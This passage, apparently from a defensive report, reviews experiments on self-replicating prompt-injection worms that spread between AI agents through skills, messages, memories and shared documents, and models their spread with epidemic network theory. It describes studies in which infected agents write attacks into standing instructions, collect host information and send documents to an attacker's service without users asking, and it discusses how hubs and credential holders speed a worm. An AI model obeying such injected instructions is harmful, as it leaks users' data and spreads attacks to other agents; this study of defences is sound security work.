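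In Morris II, the software did much of the copying. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that the kind of store from which the e-mail assistant retrieved messages keeps incoming text word for word, so the attack doesn't have to persuade the agent to adopt that text. Zhang and colleagues add that the infection lasted only while the assistant kept retrieving the poisoned e-mail.

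Newer agents have lasting memories and files of standing instructions that they load at every start, and an attack can persist in either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Zha and Wang of worms that live in such files, restart on a schedule and spread between agent platforms through shared messaging apps. The paper also reports a large experiment of its own.

### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentWorm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. The copies ran on one machine but had separate files, and they could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. In each trial, an infected agent tried to infect a clean one by sharing a web link, recommending a skill or sending instructions in a message. The attack also carried one of three harmful tasks, such as collecting information about the host. The researchers ran each combination of method and task 50 times on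 each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent wrote the attack into its standing instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then passed the attack on during an ordinary conversation.

| Model | Success by the skill route | Success by all routes, first attempt | Success by all routes, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
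| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 87% | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 53% | 22% | 40% |
| Average | 82% | 46% | 63% |

Skills succeeded far more often than direct messages, which worked in 55% of trials, or web links, which worked in 51%. The gap was widest for GLM-5, where skills succeeded 90% of the time and each of the other routes 39%. Agents apparently trust a skill's setup instructions more than the same request from a stranger.

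The choice of harmful task seems to have affected the spread, although the researchers conclude that it made no difference. Success ranged from 69% for the mildest task to 57% for the one that fetched commands from the attacker. With 750 trials of each, that gap is too large to be chance. For Kimi-K2.5, success by the skill route fell from 74% to 40%. A worm that does nothing except spread might therefore succeed more often than one carrying any of these tasks.

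Zhang and colleagues also let the worm spread along chains of up to five further agents. It averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through direct messages. They ran only 30 chains for each route, apparently using the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was also the easiest to infect. The average of 4.8 is therefore probably close to a best case for the attacker.

The long chains also depended on a skill that never changed, because every infected agent recommended the attacker's original. In the trials, the researchers installed the skill packages in advance on a private network, so no agent searched ClawHub or published anything there. AgentWorm therefore spreads through agents' recommendations rather than by publishing itself.

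The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, in 57% of 60 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 69%. The researchers tested only MiniMax-M2.5 and first had to adapt the skill, because Hermes blocked the original versions every time. Hermes loads a skill's full text only when the model opens the skill, so some attempts failed because nothing in the conversation led the model to open it.

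### AgentWorm's estimate of R

Zhang and colleagues estimate R by multiplying each model's success rate by five, which gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. Five is the number of other agents they assume an infected agent meets in each "interaction cycle". They call this number conservative, but it isn't based on data about how OpenClaw's users connect their agents. With one contact per cycle, the same calculation gives an R of 0.40 to 0.84.

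The success rates come from up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. If only first attempts counted, R would be 1.1 to 3.1, and Kimi-K2.5 would be barely above the threshold. Retries therefore matter a good deal for that model, but the number of contacts matters more.

The contacts also have to be new. Suppose an agent belongs to a single group chat with five others, one of which infected it. The agent that infected it has probably already tried to infect the other four as well. The worm may infect the whole group in one cycle and then stop spreading, unless a member also belongs to another group. The researchers' model doesn't have this problem because every agent meets a random selection of 40,000 others in each cycle.

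Their figure is also a rate per cycle, closer to K for Code Red than to R. In their main projection, owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average and the agent makes 100 contacts in that time, or five per cycle. The paper therefore also gives a much higher figure, 21 to 32, for the ratio of infection to removal. If five is instead the total number of agents that an infected agent ever meets, R is 2.0 to 4.2, before subtracting agents already infected.

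The researchers project that the worm would reach nearly all vulnerable agents in seven or eight cycles with MiniMax-M2.5, but a cycle has no fixed length. Those cycles could take an afternoon for agents in a busy chat or months for agents that rarely meet. The researchers accept that spread would be slower in practice, because real channels carry other messages and people might notice the odd requests.

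The trials are more useful as a measure of one step. They show that an agent often installs and obeys a malicious skill when another agent recommends it, which bears on *a*, the number of agents that each infected agent infects through recommendations. They can't be used to estimate q or m, because no agent published anything.

### Copying within one library

In EVOMAL, agents did make the new copies themselves. Wu and colleagues planted malicious tools in a library and let coding agents imitate them when writing new tools. They tested six models on 153 software tasks. Depending on the model, the agent added a new malicious tool to the library on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted.

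The planted tools were designed to encourage copying, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks without that feature. The rate rose to as much as 86.7% when the researchers wrote the tools' descriptions to suit one family of tasks, which suggests that a malicious entry is copied much more often when it appears in relevant searches.

After the researchers removed the planted tools, three of the six models stayed infected. The agent running Qwen3 wrote a malicious tool on 68% of tasks in the fifth round, even though by then agents had written every example it could copy.

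Whether this counts as spread between agents depends on the definition of a host. The paper's formal model has one agent, which reads from one library and writes back to it. The infection passes from one task to the next, so under the definition used for R, the number of infected agents stays at one, however many tools the agent writes.

If many agents shared the library, the same copying could spread the infection between them, so the result matters for companies whose coding agents pool their tools. Such a library is also much easier to infect than ClawHub because every agent can write to it, which makes q equal to 1. Wu and colleagues exclude skills that consist mainly of written instructions, which make up most of ClawHub's listings. EVOMAL shows that malicious entries can multiply through an agent's ordinary work, but not how many separate agents they would reach.

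### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to measuring R between separate agents. The experiment simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, half of them in workplaces and half in private life. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not message each other, and they read, wrote and edited documents only when their users asked. The attack started in one document. It spread only if an assistant saved it to memory and later included it in a new document that another person's assistant read.

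In the main experiment, an infected assistant sent each new document to a service run by the attacker, which put a complete copy of the attack back into the document. This makes the attack less independent than a true worm, because it needs the attacker's service to stay online and reachable.

The researchers also built three larger groups of 30 people, with three infected documents each, and ran all four models on them.

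| Model | Assistants infected, small groups | Runs reaching a second hop, small groups | Runs reaching a fourth hop, small groups | Assistants infected, large groups | Early R, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

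The first hop is infection from the original document, so a second hop means one assistant infected another. The table counts an assistant as infected if it saved the attacker's goal. Some assistants saved the goal but not the instructions for spreading it, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 71% saved both.

The researchers had a record of which documents each assistant had read, so they could work out which assistant had probably infected which. Such records are missing for most of the npm worms. The researchers used theirs to calculate R for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still clean. For those infected in the next 15 steps, R had fallen to between 0.41 and 0.94, because fewer clean assistants were left.

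The early R values are based on only 19 to 30 assistants per model. One assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others, and excluding it would lower that model's R from 2.1 to about 1.4.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the large groups to sustain an outbreak. They arranged the schedule so that each assistant could receive the attack through two to six separate documents, and outbreaks would neither die out nor infect everyone too easily. An R above 1 therefore partly reflects the schedule. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when an assistant reads an infected document. In the small groups, reading one led to infection 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

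Some assistants spread the infection far more than others. Across the 12 large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the top 20% caused 69% of the traceable infections. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception, since none of its assistants infected more than three others.

#### Why a document resembles a registry entry

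In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. Over the next 41 steps, that document directly infected 14 other assistants. Those infections and the later ones they led to made up 22 of the run's 30 infections.

Once a registry entry is public, it can likewise keep infecting agents that have never had contact with the agent that published it. The publishing agent doesn't have to do anything more, and the infections can continue even if its owner has cleaned it. In the formula for R, the number of agents infected per entry is fTe, which was 14 for this document.

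A document can also remain dangerous after one reader resists it. In another run, an assistant read one of the original documents and did not adopt the attack, but the document later reached three others that did. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. In a third run, one branch of the outbreak was inactive for 23 steps before an old document revived it, so a quiet period is weak evidence that an outbreak has ended.

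The comparison has limits. People pass documents to colleagues and friends, whereas strangers can find a registry entry by searching. The entry could therefore reach a much larger audience, but it competes with tens of thousands of others. An infected entry is easier to remove, because the registry operator can delete it in one place, while infected documents sit in many private folders.

### How copies change from hop to hop

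*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a version without the attacker's service, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the small groups. This version infected 21% of assistants. It reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a fourth in 5%.

The main reason was that infected assistants left the attack out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they did include it, they copied the spreading instructions word for word in 72% to 80% of cases. The figures for later hops are unreliable because only five infected documents remained at the third.

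AgentWorm's direct messages failed differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative with each hop, until a coordinator's order read like a colleague's suggestion. The difference probably comes from the design of the two attacks. AgentWorm added a standing rule to send the attack along with routine replies, so agents seldom left it out. An assistant writing a report for its user has no such rule, and the attack is unrelated to the report.

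Papadopoulos and colleagues studied copying over longer chains. In their experiment, an infected agent had a short conversation with a clean one, then both lost their memory of it and kept only their files. If the clean agent had become infected, it then met the next clean agent. Some messages were still spreading after ten hops, but their meaning had changed. One that began as advocacy of American dominance turned into a document about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. In another, the position on AI rights disappeared and only the idea of a chain of minds remained.

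A skill that lost its harmful part but kept the instruction to republish could therefore still fill a registry with copies.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite the messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. The successful versions tended to include instructions to copy the message exactly, and their infection rates stayed almost constant from hop to hop. Exact copying could be easier with a self-publishing skill, because an agent can upload the files without rewriting them.

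How often an agent spread the message also depended heavily on where it stored it. Among agents infected later in the chain, 88% put the message in the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw-style agents load at every start. They infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never brought it up again. An installed skill is closer to a message stored elsewhere, since the model may not open it. A skill that also changes the agent's standing instructions, as devinism does, would avoid this problem.

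### Attempts on open networks

These experiments put agents in direct contact and often gave them little else to do. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with tasks to finish were less likely to pass the message on, mainly because they forgot about it. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

To test more realistic conditions, the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the same search for effective messages failed there. A post sometimes infected the first agent that read it, but that agent's posts were too diluted to infect another. The researchers got moderate spread on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, only when ordinary code did part of the copying.

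They then looked for real cases among 1.4 million Moltbook posts collected up to 18 March 2026. After removing a spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts designed to spread themselves, from around 400 accounts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at nearly the same times and a few other agents followed their instructions. When the seven stopped, the others soon did too. The researchers found no clear sign of spread from agent to agent, although their filter relied on explicit language and could have missed subtler cases.

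OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that it had found self-replicating prompt injections (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). It saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the injections appeared in June during the training of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI was using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make the model more robust.

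According to CBINEWS, OpenAI had added self-replication to the attacker's goals, so the injection had to make the model repeat it in an outgoing channel. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says these injections emerged during training, which could suggest that self-replication arose by itself. The examples include an e-mail whose text an assistant copied into its reply, an attack that a model copied into a file, and a Slack message that an agent forwarded after following several links. They show that recent models can complete the copying step, but CBINEWS gives no success rates or chain lengths from which to estimate R.

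### Older and newer models

Newer models are not consistently harder to infect. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, resisted infection less well than GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, while GPT-5.6 Luna resisted it much better than both. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not infect Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits from the Sonnet result, though they also report that Haiku was vulnerable. Sonnet and Gemini often refused because they recognised the self-replication itself as harmful, and a short warning about such messages protected Haiku nearly as well.

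The percentages from different studies are not comparable, because each study used its own attacks and definition of infection. The cost of finding an attack gives a better comparison within one study. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 test runs and $1.71 in model fees to find an attack that spread on GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and $199 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Because of the cost, the researchers stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant, and did not try the strongest models available. These results suggest that better models are more expensive to attack, though $199 would not deter a serious attacker.

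The agents in these experiments were also unusually easy to infect as a group, because all the agents in a run used the same model. Agents that use a public registry run many different models. If an attack works only on models that half of the agents use, e and R are both halved.

### The step that nobody has tested

Together, the experiments cover much of a self-publishing skill's cycle, but they leave a gap in the middle.

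| Step | Closest experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds the malicious entry | Wu and colleagues: automatic search of a tool library | A public registry with many competing entries |
| It follows the instructions | Zhang and colleagues: 82% success by the skill route | Skills that an agent found by itself |
| It uses a credential to publish a copy | None | The whole step |
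| The copy passes the registry's checks | None | The whole step |
| Other agents fetch the copy | *Share-Borne AI Virus*: documents passed between users | Strangers who search a registry or install updates |
| The copy can still spread | Papadopoulos and colleagues: chains of up to ten hops | Copies in the form of skill packages |

No experiment has tested whether a skill could make an agent with a publishing credential upload a copy of the skill that then infects other agents.

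*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides the closest evidence on whether infected agents would upload a skill. In its experiments, 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent at least one document to the attacker's service during unrelated tasks, without their users asking. Agents that will upload private documents to an unknown server might also upload a skill to a familiar registry. But the attacker's service accepted anything it received, whereas ClawHub requires a token and screens each release. A model might also be less likely to follow an instruction to publish under its owner's name.

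Researchers could test the missing step safely on a private registry. They could give publishing credentials to a known share of agents, such as one in ten, and record every upload and installation. The number of copies uploaded per infected agent would give qm, and the number of agents infected per copy would give fTe. The agents would need ordinary work and a reason to search for skills, because if the researchers told them to install each new entry, the researchers would again be choosing R in advance.

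## How the shape of the network changes the threshold

The formula R = q × m × f × T × e uses averages, so its result can be badly wrong when a few publishers have most of the users. A worm that dies out among typical agents may still spread through one popular publisher.

### Sparse and local contact

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and White, published the first full mathematical model of computer virus spread in 1991. Viruses then travelled mainly on floppy disks, and most people exchanged disks with only a few others. Serazzi and Zanero explain in *Computer Virus Propagation Models* that the model also gave each contact a direction, because some computers, such as a dealer's, mostly supplied software and others mostly received it.

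In the simplest version, every computer has about d contacts. An infected computer infects each contact at rate β, and owners clean infected computers at rate γ, after which they can catch the virus again. This gives

dI/dt = βdI(1 − I/N) − γI

R is βd/γ, so the virus dies out if β/γ is below 1/d. If β/γ is 0.2, for example, the virus dies out when each computer has four contacts (R is 0.8) but can spread when each has six (R is 1.2).

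The equation assumes that contacts are spread randomly across the whole network. But people mostly exchanged disks within a workplace or a circle of friends, so a virus soon ran out of nearby computers to infect. In the extreme case, computers form a long row and each is in contact only with its neighbours. Only the computers at the two ends of the infected stretch can then infect new ones, so the number of infections grows by a steady amount instead of doubling.

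IBM's records are consistent with this. White, Kephart and Chess followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years and saw fewer than 10% of the known DOS viruses in real incidents (*Computer Viruses*, 1995). Even successful viruses took months or years to become widespread. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the failure of most viruses to spread partly to their being below the threshold, and the slow growth of the others to people exchanging software locally.

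Serazzi and Zanero doubt that either assumption held after the Internet arrived. For skills, the contact pattern depends on the route. Engineers who copy skills between their company's repositories spread them locally, much as people did when they swapped disks, but a public registry lets every publisher reach every agent.

### Networks with hubs

In a scale-free network, most nodes have few links, but a small number of hubs have many. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied a network where the share of nodes with d links falls roughly as 1/d³. They found that the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, so even a barely infectious virus can persist.

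The reason is that infections travel along links, and a random link is more likely to lead to a node that has many of them. A node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be at the end of a random link as a node with one, and once infected it can infect 100 times as many others. Because the number of links counts twice, the threshold for β/γ in this model is

average of d / average of d²

As the network grows, its largest hubs grow too, so the average of d² increases without limit and the threshold falls towards zero. May and Anderson had worked out the effect of uneven contact numbers for HIV in 1988. Their work is the oldest treatment listed in the online bibliography *Epidemics (or Epidemic Models) on Networks*.

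A virus can persist in such a network and still be very rare. Nodes in the researchers' simulated networks had six links on average, so the average-contact rule would put the threshold at β/γ = 1/6, or about 0.17. Their formula for the long-run share of infected nodes is approximately 2exp(−γ/(3β)). When β/γ is 0.1, this gives 7%, although the average-contact rule predicts extinction. At 0.05 the share is 0.25%, and at 0.02 it is about one node in nine million. A registry with 85,000 entries would be free of the virus in that last case, so a real network has a threshold, though it may be very low.

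Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain records of 814 real computer viruses. Many disappeared within two months, but others survived at low levels for a year or more, long after antivirus software could remove them. Their model reproduces both the low levels and the long survival.

The result assumes that links are spread very unequally among nodes and that nodes can be infected repeatedly. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* extends it to networks in which the share of nodes with d links declines at a rate between 1/d² and 1/d³, but if the share declines faster than 1/d⁴, outbreaks behave as they would in a network without hubs. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, Lloyd, who reached somewhat different conclusions with May, objected to the assumption of repeated infection. This objection is weaker for skills, since agents can be reinfected.

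### The largest eigenvalue

Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues found a rule in 2003 that works for a network of any shape. Their fuller account, *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008), represents the network as a matrix with a row and a column for each node, containing 1 where two nodes share a link and 0 elsewhere. If λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the infection dies out when

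β/γ < 1/λ

Each extra step through the network multiplies the number of possible routes by about λ, the eigenvalue, and the infection's strength along any one route by about β/γ. Infections therefore multiply by βλ/γ per step, and they die down if that number is below 1. If every node has exactly d links, λ equals d and the rule is the same as Kephart and White's.

A star network, in which one hub links to n outer nodes that have no other links, shows why the average is misleading. Let the hub have weight x and each outer node weight y. By the definition of an eigenvalue, λx = ny and λy = x, so λ² = n and λ = √n. The square root appears because the infection takes two steps to go from the hub to an outer node and back, as with agents and registry entries.

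With 10,000 outer nodes, λ is 100 and the threshold for β/γ is 0.01. Nodes have two links on average, so the average-contact rule gives a threshold of 0.5, which is 50 times too high. The formula with d² gives 0.0002, which is 50 times too low. In the researchers' simulations, the change from extinction to persistence occurred where the eigenvalue rule predicted.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also calculated λ for real networks. The last column shows how many times too high the average-contact threshold would be.

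| Network | Nodes | Average links per node | λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Internet routing between large networks | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75 | 13 |
| E-mail contacts of Enron staff | 33,696 | 21.5 | 118 | 5.5 |
| E-mail inside a research institute | 1,049 | 70.6 | 83 | 1.2 |
| Random network | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 |

The average works well for the research institute, where most people write to many colleagues, but poorly for Internet routing, which depends on a few large hubs.

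The rule assumes that infection can pass both ways along every link, at the same rate everywhere, and that recovered nodes can be infected again. It also treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent. But infected nodes cluster, so some of their attempts reach nodes that are already infected, and the rule tends to overestimate spread. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*, extended the rule to more than 25 models, including some with permanent immunity. The rule can predict less about a star network when immunity is permanent, because an outbreak has only one chance to pass through the hub.

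Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, add that a finite network always clears itself eventually, because the infection always has some chance of dying out and cannot come back once it does. Above the threshold, this can take so long that it makes no practical difference. They also point out that λ is never smaller than the average number of links, so in a network where infection passes both ways, an estimate from average contacts can understate the danger but never overstate it.

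### A registry as a network

Links in a registry run one way, from an entry to the agents that fetch it and from an agent to the entries it can publish. *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks* (Xu, Lu and Xu, 2012) distinguishes push-based spread, in which infected computers attack others, from pull-based spread, in which healthy computers fetch the infection themselves, as agents do when they fetch a self-publishing skill.

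The star result therefore doesn't carry over directly to a popular skill. If 10,000 agents use a skill and none of them can publish, a poisoned version could infect all 10,000 but spread no further. The eigenvalue of that one-way star is zero. The worm can spread further only if some of those agents hold credentials for entries that other agents will fetch.

The spread also depends on the order of events. *Share-Borne AI Virus* models documents and assistants as a network in which each link has a time, because a reader can catch only what a document contained when they opened it. Likewise, an agent that installed a skill before the worm infected that skill stays clean until it fetches an update, so a list of past users overstates the number of agents at risk.

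#### The average of the product

To calculate R, one should multiply the factors for each agent first and average the results afterwards:

R = average of (q × m × f × T × e)

For a single agent, q is either 1 or 0. Multiplying the separate averages gives the same answer only if the factors are unrelated. If publishers with many skills also tend to have popular ones, R is higher than the product of the averages.

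In the earlier low case, 20 of every 1,000 infected agents hold a credential and R is 0.12. The following example replaces one of those 20 with a popular publisher. In this example, half of all fetches lead to infection.

| Infected agents | Number | Entries poisoned by each | New agents fetching each entry before removal | Infections caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a credential | 980 | 0 | – | 0 |
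| Ordinary publishers | 19 | 3 | 4 | 114 |
| Popular publisher | 1 | 10 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 2,114 |

R is now 2.1, and one agent in a thousand has caused 95% of the infections. Averaging each factor separately would wrongly put R below the threshold of 1. The average publisher in the example poisons 3.35 entries, and the publishers' fetch figures average 23.8, which gives an R of 0.02 × 3.35 × 23.8 × 0.5, or about 0.8.

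The example assumes that newly infected agents are a random sample of all agents. If they are not, R is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with a row and a column for each kind of agent.

#### When extra links do not help a worm

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a threshold for false claims that spread between language-model agents. The paper's R is also a largest eigenvalue. It rises with the number of links if agents send the same number of messages along every link, but stays the same if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its contacts.

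The researchers tested the first case with six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and 36 invented questions. An agent with a false answer convinced an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is one contact in three each time. They had told each agent how reliable its sources were, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that spread increases in proportion to the number of contacts, but it cannot show how readily agents accept false answers in ordinary use.

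Both cases can occur on a registry. Each update goes to that skill's users, so a worm that poisons ten established skills reaches roughly ten times as many agents as one that poisons a single skill, if the skills have different users. New entries that compete for the same searches are closer to the second case.

### How concentrated packages and skills are

The best-known measurements of npm are several years old. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and that an attacker with access to a very small number of maintainers' accounts could have put malicious code into most packages on the registry. The November 2025 worm was similarly concentrated, with two packages causing most of its infections.

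The skill format does not require skills to depend on one another, so a poisoned skill usually reaches only the agents that fetch it. But skills can share a hub outside the registry, such as the abandoned web addresses that AIR registered. The owner of those addresses could have changed what hundreds of skills did without publishing anything.

Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated too. The shares that Xiong and Zhang report imply that in June 2026 the top 1% of listings averaged about 20,000 downloads each, the next 9% about 2,800 and the remaining 90% about 560. The average across all listings was 956. A download picked at random is more likely to come from a popular listing, so its listing had at least 5,200 downloads on average, about 5.5 times the overall average.

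Suppose that each publisher has one skill and that a publisher's chance of catching the worm is proportional to that skill's downloads. R would then be the product of the averages multiplied by at least that factor of 5.5, which would raise the low case from 0.12 to about 0.66. If popularity has no effect on a publisher's chance of infection, the factor is 1. Publishers of popular skills may well install more skills than other people do, but no published study appears to have measured this.

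Popular skills could also raise R if they stayed online longer, but Xiong and Zhang found no stable link between a listing's downloads and its chance of staying on ClawHub after controlling for its age and creation date. Their data cover ordinary listings, however, and a poisoned version of a popular skill might be removed sooner because more people would notice it.

Data on publishers are weaker. In the *Beyond Maliciousness* sample, only 19 of the 2,392 publishers had more than 20 listings, but the sample leaves out the most popular skills, which are the most likely hubs. The paper also doesn't record which publishers use one another's skills, and nobody can calculate the registry's eigenvalue without that information.

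### Outbreaks that die out by luck

Dispersion is how unevenly onward infections are distributed among infected hosts. Two worms with the same R can have very different chances of starting an outbreak if a few hosts cause nearly all of one worm's spread.

A branching process gives the size of this effect. Let p₀ be the chance that an infected agent infects nobody, p₁ the chance that it infects one other, and so on. An outbreak that starts from one agent dies out only if every branch that grows from it dies out. If z is the chance that this happens, then

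z = p₀ + p₁z + p₂z² + p₃z³ + …

and z is the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

In the example with the popular publisher, 98% of infected agents infect nobody, 1.9% infect six others and 0.1% infect 2,000. The equation becomes

z = 0.98 + 0.019z⁶ + 0.001z²⁰⁰⁰

and its solution is about 0.999. A worm with an R of 2.1 would therefore die out 999 times in 1,000 if it started from a single random agent. Nearly all its hope of spreading lies in reaching a popular publisher before it runs out of infected agents. An attacker who started with 1,000 infected agents would have a 62% chance of success.

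Epidemiologists usually describe dispersion with a single number, k, which is small when a few hosts cause most infections. They assume that onward infections follow a negative binomial distribution, for which

z = (1 + R(1 − z)/k)^(−k)

The table uses R = 2 throughout.

| k | Infected agents that infect nobody | Chance of dying out from one agent | Chance of dying out from eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
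| Very large | 14% | 20% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 40% |

The k = 1 row matches the earlier case with constant rates of infection and removal. In the large groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody. The spread of a self-publishing skill would be far more uneven if only 2% of agents held credentials, because the other 98% could not pass it on.

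A worm's chance of spreading also depends on where it starts. Berger, Borgs and colleagues (2005) proved in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet* that in a network with hubs, a weakly infectious virus is much less likely to take off from a typical node than the average over all nodes suggests, because the few hubs raise that average. An attacker who starts with a stolen credential for a popular skill avoids the stage at which most outbreaks would fail. The TanStack and ChainDrop attacks both began with popular packages.

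Chance affects how far a claim spreads even when all agents are alike. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents, each with the same number of links, and ran each version 500 times. With R at 1.2, the false claim reached seven or more agents in about 20% of runs, close to the 17% chance that a simple branching process survives. With R at 0.64, it still reached that many in 5% of runs.

A few failed worms are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. The Tensorlake worm's apparent failure to spread, for example, could mean that its R was low or just that no one with popular packages installed it in time. A small outbreak doesn't prove that R is above 1, either.

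### Where to stop a worm

A hub speeds up a worm because it turns one infection into thousands within a single generation. Serazzi and Zanero describe the same effect in Zou and colleagues' simulations of an e-mail worm, where the worm spread considerably faster if people with many contacts caught it early.

Protecting the popular publisher in the example would cut R from 2.1 to 0.11, while protecting all 19 ordinary publishers instead would only cut it to 2.0. The registry's operator can look up which accounts have the most users before an outbreak begins, whereas a worm that starts from a random agent has to find them by chance.

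Download counts alone can miss some of the most important entries, though. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe two tightly connected groups joined by a single node. That node has only two links, fewer than any other, but removing it lowers the largest eigenvalue about twice as much as removing a typical member of either group.

A skill that helps people publish skills could play a similar role on a registry. The "ClawHub Publishing Workflow" had only 98 downloads, but most of its users probably have a publishing credential. If 98 agents with credentials used a poisoned version and half caught the worm, it would gain 49 credentials. If only 2% of the users of a skill for the general public could publish, that skill would need 4,900 users to yield as many credentials at the same infection rate.

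## Removal, patching and immunization

Immunizing a host means making it unable to catch or pass on a worm, whether by a patch, a setting or a block. Defenders only need to immunize enough hosts to bring the effective R below 1. The number depends on how high R was initially and which hosts they choose.

### The share of hosts that must be immune

Suppose that an infected host would infect R others if none were immune. If a random share v of hosts is immune, only 1 − v of those infections happen, so the effective reproduction number is R(1 − v). This is below 1 when

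v > 1 − 1/R

| R | Share that must be immune |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

According to *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003), measles requires 95% immunity. That level corresponds to an R of 20.

An outbreak can still be large when immunity barely passes the threshold. With R = 3 and 70% of agents immune, the effective R is 0.9, and 1,000 infected agents would lead to about 9,000 more infections before the worm died out. With 80% immune, they would lead to 1,500 more. The formula assumes that protection always works. If a setting stops the worm on only 80% of the agents that use it, a worm with R = 10 still has an effective R of 2 when every agent uses the setting.

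Agents with publishing credentials matter most to the spread of a self-publishing skill. In the earlier high case, R was 3 and 20% of agents held a credential. Immunizing two-thirds of those holders, or 13% of all agents, would bring R down to 1. Immunizing only the agents without credentials would not slow the worm's growth, because each infected credential holder would still infect three others. But agents without credentials can still catch the worm and lose data to it, so their owners have reason to protect them too.

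### Choosing which hosts to protect

Random immunization works poorly when a few hubs cause most infections. In the earlier example with one popular publisher per thousand agents, R was 2.1, so 53% of all agents would have to be immune to stop the spread if they were chosen at random. Immunizing only the popular publishers, 0.1% of all agents, would also stop it. Cohen and colleagues show that in large scale-free networks, random immunization has to cover nearly every node if the share of nodes with d links declines at a rate between 1/d² and 1/d³.

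*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* compares antivirus software to random immunization, since each owner decides whether to keep it up to date. The software protects owners who update it, but the paper argues that this random pattern of protection is why computer viruses survived long after the software could detect them.

Cohen and colleagues proposed a method called acquaintance immunization for protecting hubs when nobody knows which nodes they are. Defenders pick a random node, then pick one of its contacts at random and immunize only the contact. Because random links tend to lead to well-connected nodes, the method tends to find hubs. In the star network described earlier, the hub is the only contact of each of the 10,000 outer nodes, so the first attempt is almost certain to protect it.

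Acquaintance immunization needs to cover only about 25% of nodes in the same networks where random immunization has to cover nearly all of them. Immunizing only contacts that at least two nodes have named lowers the figure further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) describes another method that uses only local information. In tests on three real social networks and a model network, it worked nearly as well as targeting the hubs directly.

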